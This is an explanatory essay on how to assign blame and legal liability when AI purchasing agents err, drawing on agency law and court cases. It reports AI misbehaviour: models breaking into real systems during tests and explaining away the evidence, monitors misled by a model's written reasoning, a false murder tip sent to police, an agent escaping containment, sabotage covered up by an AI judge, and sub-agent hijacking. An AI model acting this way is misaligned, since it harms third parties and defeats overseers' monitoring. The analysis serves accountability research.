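Suppose the workshop manager copied the wrong part number into the task. The agent ordered what the manager asked for, within its authority, and no outside content misled it. The failure was in the instruction, so it belongs on the company's record. The mistake was honest and the company paid for the return, so the wholesaler might deduct one point, compared with 15 for disowning a valid order.

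The wholesaler need not mark down the agent's record unless the agent had good reason to query the instruction. If the agent had just read a stock list showing 60 sets of rear pads on the shelf, it would have done better to ask the manager before ordering more. The wholesaler could note the failure to ask but treat it as less serious than a wrong choice, since an agent that queries every instruction would be of little use to the workshop.

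Now suppose the manager asked for front pads, and the agent opened the right catalogue page but copied the part number from the line below. The agent didn't follow its instruction, so the failure goes on its record. The company's score stays the same unless someone there had reason to expect the mistake, for instance because the wholesaler had already reported two such mix-ups and received no reply. The wholesaler should also check other customers' orders. If three more firms began to confuse front and rear pads after Monday's update, the developer probably released a defect, and the wholesaler should hold similar orders from every agent on that version.

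Without the manager's original instruction, the wholesaler can't tell which of these two stories is true. If it blames the agent for the manager's mistake, it will lower the agent's limit and start ringing the workshop to confirm orders. Those calls won't catch the next wrong order, because the manager still has the wrong number and will confirm it.

### Anthropic's tests that reached the internet

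In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

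Several of the failures were organisational. Someone misconfigured the test environment. The prompts gave the models false information about their surroundings and did not specify which systems they were allowed to target. The models ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released products, which is normal in such tests but removed a layer of protection. Anthropic's checks before release had also failed to reveal how badly the models might behave. Its first search for incidents, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A later search of about 481 million found it again but no others as serious.

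The models failed too. Anthropic found that they tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, which it calls biased reasoning, and that they kept pursuing their task when doing so could cause harm, which it calls recklessness. They did not pursue goals of their own or try to hide what they had done.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covered the three incidents the company then knew about. At first, Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew this interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said.

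To test the models' explanations, Anthropic restarted them from points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, usually carried on when the signs of a real system became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Telling Opus 4.7 clearly what it was authorised to do would therefore probably have helped, whereas the fault in Mythos 5 was more fundamental.

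Such reruns are a practical form of the but-for test. The purchasing-service firm could restart its agent from just before the wrong order, correct the part number in the instruction and see what the agent buys. The firm should repeat the test many times, because the agent can act differently on each run. For example, one of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but in most reruns it continued.

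Anthropic also compared models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Because the set-up was the same, the difference came from the models. Anthropic is cautious about how well these results predict behaviour outside a simulation.

Anthropic traced part of the problem to its own training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises designed to teach the model to respect boundaries. Its staff found the version without the exercises more usable, and tests at the time showed only a small loss in alignment, so it released that one. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. This is a developer's failure, and it helps explain the model's behaviour. The behaviour still belongs on the model's record, because someone deciding whether to use Mythos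 5 needs to know how it behaves, whatever the reason.

Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet. The misconfiguration therefore passes the but-for test, but it doesn't fully explain the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a correct configuration would not have been enough to make the model safe.

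Anthropic developed the models, commissioned the tests and investigated the results, so it had an interest in the outcome. Its September report is more credible because it moved blame from a partner's configuration towards Anthropic's own models and training. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts.

The incidents show that an agent's log can mislead anyone who relies on it. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only the actions and their results. The model's claim to be in a simulation had misled the monitor. An investigator should therefore read what an agent did before reading its stated reasons.

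### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In the second case, the harm had two parts with different causes. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form saying it might have information about one of them. The police responded that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026).

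Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip.

The organisation and the model share responsibility for the tip itself. A task that sends a model to random live pages will eventually take it to one where a made-up entry matters, so whoever designed the task should have kept the model away from real forms. The model also chose to make a false claim about a murder, when a sensible employee with the same task would have skipped that page. The flaw in the task design belongs on Anthropic's record as principal, and the false claim belongs on the model's.

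The delay was entirely Anthropic's failure. The company could have monitored what its model sent to outside websites, and the police had no way of knowing a test was under way. Even if an investigator excused the original task as an oversight, 81 days of silence would be strong evidence of poor supervision.

Anderson describes another incident from the same Anthropic report, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. This points more clearly to a failure by the agent. The two incidents would look the same to the people running the websites, because both sites received forms they should not have.

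### When one agent delegates to another

A purchasing agent may give part of its job to a sub-agent, such as one that compares prices. *KYA* has an unusual rule that if the sub-agent misbehaves, the software deducts points from the agent that delegated to it and leaves the sub-agent's trust score unchanged.

The rule is a response to attacks in which someone takes over a sub-agent and uses it to influence the delegating agent, which breaks no rule itself. *KYA* cites research in which such attacks succeeded 40% to 78% of the time against undefended systems. If only the sub-agent lost points, the delegating agent could replace it after each incident without losing any itself. Deducting points from the delegating agent gives whoever runs it a reason to choose sub-agents carefully.

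However, the rule can hide the source of the problem. Suppose the purchasing-service firm runs ten purchasing agents, and all of them use the same price-comparison sub-agent. Every agent starts at 50, and a data leak costs 10 points. If the sub-agent leaks two confidential price lists while working for each purchasing agent, each of the ten ends up with

50 − 10 − 10 = 30

All ten are now risky, but the sub-agent that leaked 20 price lists still has its starting score of 50. An eleventh purchasing agent that checked the sub-agent's score before hiring it would see no warning.

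*KYA* partly makes up for this with its separate risk score, which rises by up to 25 points when an agent delegates to risky agents. In the paper's bank example, an agent that sorts loan applications has 8 points added to its risk score for delegating to a high-risk agent. But this works only if the software has identified the sub-agent as risky, and the deduction rule may keep the relevant evidence off the sub-agent's record.

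The rule also takes no account of how careful the delegating agent was. The agent loses 10 points for a leak whether it hired a sub-agent with a long, clean record or the first one it found. The rule deducts points only from agents, so the workshop manager, who has their own row in *KYA*, loses none even if they chose the sub-agent and ignored complaints about it.

An auditor should check whose score the monitoring software lowers after a failure. Each event has a label identifying the responsible agent. By default, this is the key of the agent that the software is attached to. If a sub-agent has its own monitoring, the default would presumably lower the sub-agent's score instead of its delegator's. The auditor can test this by making a sub-agent attempt a forbidden call and seeing whose score falls.

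A better rule would make two entries, one deducting points from the sub-agent for the leak and the other deducting points from the delegating agent for poor selection or supervision, depending on what the delegating agent could have known. The investigator would then ask the fifth question about the people in charge. *KYA* already logs the messages in which one agent delegates to another, so its logs contain much of the evidence needed.

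### Responsibility along a chain of contracts

Tomašev and colleagues also pass responsibility upwards, but through contracts. They write that agents "cannot absolve themselves of accountability by blaming subcontractors". Suppose the bus company hires the purchasing-service firm, whose agent uses a third company's lookup agent to find part numbers. The lookup agent returns the wrong number, and the mistake costs the bus company €180. The bus company has no contract with the third company, so it claims the money from the service firm, which then claims it from the third company.

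Each party also checks the one directly below it. The service firm's agent verifies the lookup agent's work and sends a signed report up the chain. The bus company does not have to inspect the lookup agent, but it does have to make sure the service firm's checks are sound, perhaps through an independent certificate.

Both schemes hold the delegator responsible for its choice. The contract scheme also passes the penalty down to the party that made the mistake, which *KYA*'s deduction does not. Tomašev and colleagues would lower the reputation of whoever did the faulty work even if the error is found after the dispute period ends. *KYA*'s rule is faster because the software deducts points as soon as it detects misconduct, without anyone having to bring a claim.

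Contracts work only if each party can pay. Software has no money unless someone gives it some, so the agreements have to bind the companies behind the agents. If the third company's contract limits claims to €50, the service firm has to bear the other €130. The service firm may pay the whole €180 after doing every reasonable check, so the wholesaler should record who paid separately from whose failure it was.

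In a long chain, nobody can expect the workshop manager to inspect the fifth sub-agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. They also want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom, so that an investigator can trace an order back to the person who first gave it.

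Asking a human has its own risks. People who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which an organisation includes someone with no real control over the outcome just to take the blame. A logged approval is therefore not enough to record a failure against the manager. The investigator should check whether the manager had the time and information to notice the problem, and the power to stop it.

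Long chains can also go wrong without an obvious mistake at any step. Suppose a manager asks for four weeks' stock of brake pads. The purchasing agent requests 40 sets, and a sub-agent searches for the 40 cheapest sets that fit. The workshop receives pads that wear out in half the usual time. Tomašev and colleagues expect small mismatches like these to spread when agents follow any instruction that does not break a clear rule. To find where the meaning changed, the investigator has to compare every message with the manager's original words. If each agent made a small change, each should bear part of the fault.

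### How people assign blame

People don't naturally follow a procedure like this one. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with participants from the UK and the US. Each participant read a story in which someone hacked bank accounts after a conversation between a person and an AI system. They rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without that party.

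In the first experiment, 50 participants read about a user who told an AI to generate money, without saying how. The AI decided to hack bank accounts. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45.

The second experiment recruited 159 people, although the paper's group sizes add up to 162. It compared this story of misalignment with one of misuse, in which the user explicitly told the AI to hack the accounts. In the misuse story, participants now blamed the user more than the AI, with ratings of 87 and 47. In a third version, the AI chose both the goal and the method, but the ratings did not differ significantly from those for the version where it chose only the method.

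The third experiment, with 160 participants, swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to generate money and the person decided to hack accounts, participants rated the person's blame at 94 and the AI's at 26. An AI that made the same decision in the second experiment was rated 74, so participants judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same choice.

The fourth experiment, with another 160 people, added the AI's developer to the stories. In the misuse story, the developer knew from testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway. In the misalignment story, the developer had not tested it properly, and the user went shopping while it worked. The table compares the blame ratings with those from the second experiment.

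| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, no developer mentioned | 87 | 47 | – |
| Misuse, with a developer | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Misalignment, no developer mentioned | 50 | 74 | – |
| Misalignment, with a developer | 36 | 68 | 82 |

In the misalignment story, adding a developer lowered the user's blame by 13 points, as well as ratings of how far the user had caused the losses and could have foreseen them. The AI's ratings did not change significantly. The user's blame fell even though the new story gave participants an extra reason to criticise the user, who had left the AI unsupervised. In the misuse story, adding a developer barely affected how much participants blamed the user who had ordered the crime.

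The evidence for this shift is moderate. It comes from comparing two separately recruited groups, and the fall in the user's blame only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044). But the fifth experiment, with 160 more participants, had a similar result. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the user's blame in the misalignment story fell from 50 to 28. Participants could give every party a high rating, so they didn't have to blame one party less in order to blame another more.

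These experiments measure opinions about invented events whose facts were certain, so they can't show who deserves the blame in a real case. They do suggest how an investigator could go wrong. A clerk at the wholesaler who hears about a faulty software update may become more lenient towards the firm that ignored three warnings about it, although the firm's conduct was the same. Before judging anyone, the investigator should list every party that could have contributed, then assess each one on the evidence about its own conduct.

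## Holding the principal liable

Who has to pay for a wrong order is a separate question from whose failure caused it. Suppose the bus company's purchasing agent has placed 500 orders, got 498 of them right and earned a score of 95. If it then orders rear brake pads instead of front ones, the bus company will normally still owe the wholesaler for them. The score estimates how often the agent makes mistakes, but it doesn't change who pays for them.

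### How an agent's acts bind its principal

The law of agency developed around human agents, such as brokers and company buyers. The rules in this table are common in English-speaking countries, though details vary by country.

| Basis of liability | When the principal has to pay | Example with a human agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The agent made a contract that the principal had allowed | The company's buyer orders the pads the workshop manager asked for |
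| Apparent authority | The principal gave the other party good reason to think the agent had authority | The company introduces its buyer to the wholesaler, then privately forbids gearboxes, and the buyer orders one anyway |
| Employer's liability | An employee wrongfully harmed someone in the course of work | The company's driver reverses into the wholesaler's gate while collecting parts |
| Negligence | The principal chose or supervised the agent carelessly, and the harm was foreseeable | The company keeps sending a driver who has already hit two gates |

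Actual authority covers more than the literal instruction. *Governing AI Agents*, by the law professor Noam Kolt, explains that under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, an agent must interpret instructions reasonably and may have to ask what they mean. An instruction to keep four weeks of pads in stock therefore gives a buyer some freedom over brands and quantities.

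Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led the other party to believe, so an agent can't create it just by claiming to have authority. A token that permits only brake parts protects the bus company, because a wholesaler that has read it can hardly claim to have believed the agent could buy an engine. A limit that appears only in the agent's private instructions gives the company much less protection.

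### Where the comparison with human agents strains

Under the *Restatement*, an agent must be a person or organisation with legal capacity, so software does not qualify. Kolt therefore draws on agency law for ideas about governing AI agents but does not argue that it already applies to them.

Employer's liability is awkward to apply to AI agents because it depends on whether the employee was acting within the scope of the job. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that drunkenness during working hours can fall within that scope for a seaman but not for a truck driver. Software doesn't drink, get tired or run private errands, so the usual tests give little guidance. Even if a court concluded that everything an agent does is part of its job, it would still have to decide whether that includes an order the agent placed because of instructions an attacker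 had hidden in a web page.

A human agent who commits fraud or causes an accident is also personally liable, so the victim can often claim from both the agent and the employer. An AI agent has no assets, so the victim has one fewer party to claim from.

In agency law, a principal is less likely to be liable for the wrongs of an agent that works independently. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that companies could therefore avoid liability by failing to control their AI programs. A bus company that switched off every approval step would be in a better legal position than one that supervised its agent. Kolt also doubts that liability for AI agents should be limited to foreseeable harm, since their behaviour is hard to predict.

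### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights. Air Canada then refused the reduction because a web page the chatbot had linked to ruled out applications after travel.

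Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

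The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and did not rely on agency law, although the blogger shyanming writes in *Agency Is Not a Metaphor* that it treated the chatbot's statement exactly like a human agent's. Negligent misrepresentation requires carelessness, and the tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have a defence. Air Canada also argued its case poorly, relying on contract terms that it never produced. Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision, so its value as a precedent is limited.

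### A model law for orders placed by software

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has proposed a rule for contracts that does not depend on carelessness. Article 7 of its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 and published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system to carry it out.

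To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited and how the parties usually dealt with each other. These factors overlap with the questions about goals, control and benefit that help to identify a principal. The system's actions can be attributed to the user even if the result was unexpected or the user did not know about each step. If the purchasing-service firm counts as the user, the order can still bind the bus company, because the model law leaves agency law in place.

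Article 8, which countries may leave out, makes an exception. The wholesaler cannot rely on an order if the bus company could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. The wholesaler can insist on payment for 40 sets of rear pads, because that order looks normal, but would be unwise to ship 4,000 sets to a company with 60 buses without ringing the workshop first. The exception can cover programming errors and outside interference, but not a person's own typing mistakes.

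UNCITRAL distinguishes attribution, which identifies the person behind an action, from liability, which is what that person owes under other law. The bus company keeps any claim it has against the service firm. Under Article 10, unless another law provides otherwise, using an automated system is no excuse for breaking a legal rule, and the guide extends this to breaking a contract.

The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, but companies can write similar rules into their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms, which the European Law Institute had not approved as of May.

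### Google's summaries and the Munich court

A regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries Google's AI writes for some searches (LG München I, 2026). In January 2026, two related publishing companies found that searching for their name with the German word for "scam" produced a summary accusing them of trapping customers in subscriptions. They told the court that the summary had mixed them up with unrelated firms.

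Google replied that it only displayed other people's information, and would be liable only after someone had alerted it to an obvious violation. The court instead treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google could not use the protections EU law gives to companies that host other people's material. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports the court's reasons: the summaries use their own words, they contain claims found in no source, and victims would otherwise have no remedy. The court also rejected the argument that users should check the answers themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

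In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The court issued an interim injunction requiring Google to stop making most of the disputed claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation, but it did not award damages. Google said in June that it would appeal (*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

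The case is also simpler than the bus company's. Google ran the AI and published its output on its own site, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between an operator and a separate principal.

California has banned the kind of defence Air Canada tried. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that another person or company was at fault.

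### Why an agent's good behaviour is not enough

All these rules put pressure on companies, but not on the software that chooses what to do. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that this undermines the usual reasons for trusting a delegate. A human buyer knows beforehand that hiding a mistake may cost them their job and reputation, while an AI agent has neither to lose. After a bad order, the agent's principal pays and an engineer may change the software, but these consequences fall on others and did not deter the agent when it acted.

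DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the simulation to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing a diagnostic check, either of which might hide a real problem. A scientist could do the same, but would know it might end their career.

Training can make an agent less likely to take such shortcuts, and liability gives its owner a reason to prevent them, but neither gives the agent a personal stake in the result. DeBardeleben concludes that the missing discipline has to come from the agent's surroundings, through narrow permissions, independent review before risky actions, complete logs and a way to undo mistakes.

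The paper's main real-world case dates from July 2026. During a security test at OpenAI, an agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. DeBardeleben rejects the claim that the agent went rogue, because it was still pursuing the task OpenAI had set. OpenAI had instructed it to attempt advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

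One objection is that society already manages without accountable machines. Nobody punishes an autopilot, and the law holds its manufacturer and the airline responsible. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but replies that the threat of a lawsuit prevents harm only if it leads the company to add controls that take effect before the agent acts. If the bus company knows it will have to pay for wrong orders but still lets its agent order without limits, its liability does nothing to stop the next wrong order.

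DeBardeleben's argument is conceptual, with no measurement of how much fear of consequences improves human conduct. It is most convincing for shortcuts and concealment. Fear of dismissal would not help a buyer who honestly misread a part number, and Kolt observes that AI agents often fail through lack of competence, not motivation. Lack of self-interest also has an advantage, since an agent that doesn't want money has no reason to take a bribe from a brake-pad maker. Giving agents something to lose could therefore backfire, and DeBardeleben warns that an agent with a stake in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its faults.

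When deciding how much authority to grant an agent, principals should consider how much they could lose as well as the agent's record. Suppose the bus company raises its agent's weekly spending cap from €3,000 to €20,000 (illustrative figures) because the agent has made so few mistakes. The agent's record may justify expecting few errors, but the most it can spend wrongly in a week has risen by €17,000, and the company will have to pay. The company should add a check on large orders when it raises the cap.

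The check has to be independent of the agent. DeBardeleben describes simulated tests by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge that shared its objection chose not to report the sabotage. A second copy of the purchasing agent might repeat the first one's mistake. A simple program that compares each part number with the company's list of vehicles would probably be a better check.

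### When the responsible person has no real control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the pilots suddenly had to take over when the autopilot disconnected.

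The workshop manager could end up in this position if the company names the manager as responsible for its agent.

This is a good reason not to make the manager pay, but it doesn't excuse the bus company. The company chose to use an agent, set the agent's budget and benefits from its work.

The objection is harder to answer when the principal is a garage with two employees. Its owner can't inspect the model or negotiate the supplier's terms, so making the owner pay for everything may turn the business into a crumple zone that absorbs losses others caused. But the wholesaler had even less influence over the choice of agent. Having the garage pay the wholesaler first is fair as long as the garage can realistically recover the money from whoever was at fault.

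### When the developer could have prevented the harm

Unlike a garage, a developer can test its software on thousands of orders and fix a fault for every customer at once. Kolt suggests allocating liability according to how well each party could have prevented the harm and whether it has the resources to remedy it. By that standard, a large developer should often bear more of the cost than a small principal.

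Proving what went wrong is difficult. Cheong and colleagues note that without internal logs, it is hard to tell whether a harmful output resulted from poor testing, a risk the developer knowingly took or a reasonable compromise. Making everyone in the supply chain liable would punish companies that had little control over the result. They suggest that the law could impose strict liability, which does not depend on fault, for certain harms. It could also require a defendant that holds the evidence to prove it was not responsible.

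They cite the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which combines strict liability for defective products with presumptions that help claimants who lack information. As adopted in 2024, it covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, though, so the bus company couldn't use it to recover the cost of a wrong order.

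Under agency law, an agent with special skills must meet a higher standard of care. Kolt warns that a similar rule for AI could discourage the best-funded developers from making specialised agents and leave the work to companies that do it less well.

Defendants can share liability without making the victim wait for them to settle their dispute. Suppose a mechanic fits the wrong pads, and the bus brakes badly and does €12,000 of damage to a parked car. Suppose also that a court finds the bus company 60% responsible, because its mechanic should have checked the pads, and the developer 40%. Where the law makes them jointly liable, the car's owner can collect the full €12,000 from the bus company, which can then claim €4,800 from the developer. If each were liable only for its own share and the developer were bankrupt, the owner would receive €7,200. Joint liability therefore moves the risk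 that a defendant is bankrupt from the victim to the other defendants.

### When the principal cannot pay

Holding the principal liable achieves little if the principal has no money, as with the haulage firm that bought €18,000 of gearboxes on credit. The wholesaler usually can't recover the money from the purchasing-service firm or the developer, because neither of them bought the gearboxes. In many countries it could claim from a service firm that had placed an order without the client's authority, but the haulage firm authorised this order. The wholesaler therefore has to protect itself in advance by asking for prepayment, a deposit or a guarantee, or by buying insurance.

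Different insurance policies cover failures by the principal and by the agent. Trade credit insurance pays a seller when a customer can't, so it protects the wholesaler against a principal who can't pay. The service firm's professional liability insurance may pay when its agent makes a costly mistake, though buyers need to check whether the policy excludes losses caused by AI. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the insured party's right to sue whoever was at fault, so someone still has to establish the cause.

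Insurers also need separate evidence about the two parties. A credit insurer mainly wants to know whether the haulage firm pays its bills, while the service firm's insurer needs to know the agent's error rate and how the firm tests updates. The blogger shyanming expects insurers to ask what the agent was allowed to do, what it did and what proof exists. This is one person's opinion, but it fits how insurers investigate other claims.

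Insurance can weaken the incentive to supervise, since someone else pays for the mistakes. A deductible helps preserve that incentive. If the bus company pays, say, the first €1,000 of each loss, it still has a reason to prevent ordinary wrong orders, and the insurer covers only rare, large ones.

Faults in shared software are harder to insure than unrelated mistakes. An insurer can plan for 10,000 firms that each make a €180 mistake at different times of the year. If one update causes all 10,000 mistakes on the same night, the insurer faces €1.8 million in claims at once. It may limit what it pays for any single update, leaving its customers to pay the rest.

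### Who pays for the wrong brake pads

When 40 sets of rear pads arrive instead of front ones, the bus company owes the wholesaler €2,200. If the wholesaler agrees to take the pads back, the loss falls to the €180 cost of returning them. The table shows who pays at first and who might reimburse them, if the contracts allow it.

| Cause of the wrong order | Who pays first | Who may have to reimburse them |
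|---|---|---|
| The workshop manager copied the wrong part number | The bus company | Nobody |
| The service firm's agent misread the catalogue | The bus company | The service firm |
| A web page contained hidden instructions | The bus company | Whoever planted them, or the service firm if it had promised better protection |
| A developer's update confused front and rear parts | The bus company | The service firm, which may then claim from the developer |
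| The wholesaler listed the pads under the wrong number | The wholesaler | Nobody |

In all but the last case, the bus company pays first, whatever the agent's score, because the wholesaler received a valid order and had no reason to doubt it.

A separate record of the agent matters when the company tries to get its money back. Suppose the wholesaler's record shows two errors in the agent's 500 orders before Monday's update and six in the 40 orders since, a rise from 0.4% to 15%, and that three other customers on the same version have had the same problem. This would be strong evidence against the service firm and the developer, although the company would still need the agent's log to show that the update caused this particular mistake. A single score for the account would show only that more orders were failing, and the cause could equally be a careless new manager at the workshop.

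The record can also count against the bus company. If the service firm warned the company to check all orders after the update and the company did not, the firm can argue that the company caused part of its own loss.

In one situation, the agent's record could affect who pays first. Suppose the wholesaler has recorded two earlier mix-ups between front and rear pads but told nobody, and a third suspicious order arrives. Under a rule like UNCITRAL's article 8, the bus company could argue that it had no reason to expect the mistake and that the wholesaler should have recognised it. If the wholesaler had reported the first two, the company would find it much harder to argue that the third was unexpected. The wholesaler should therefore tell customers about the errors it records.
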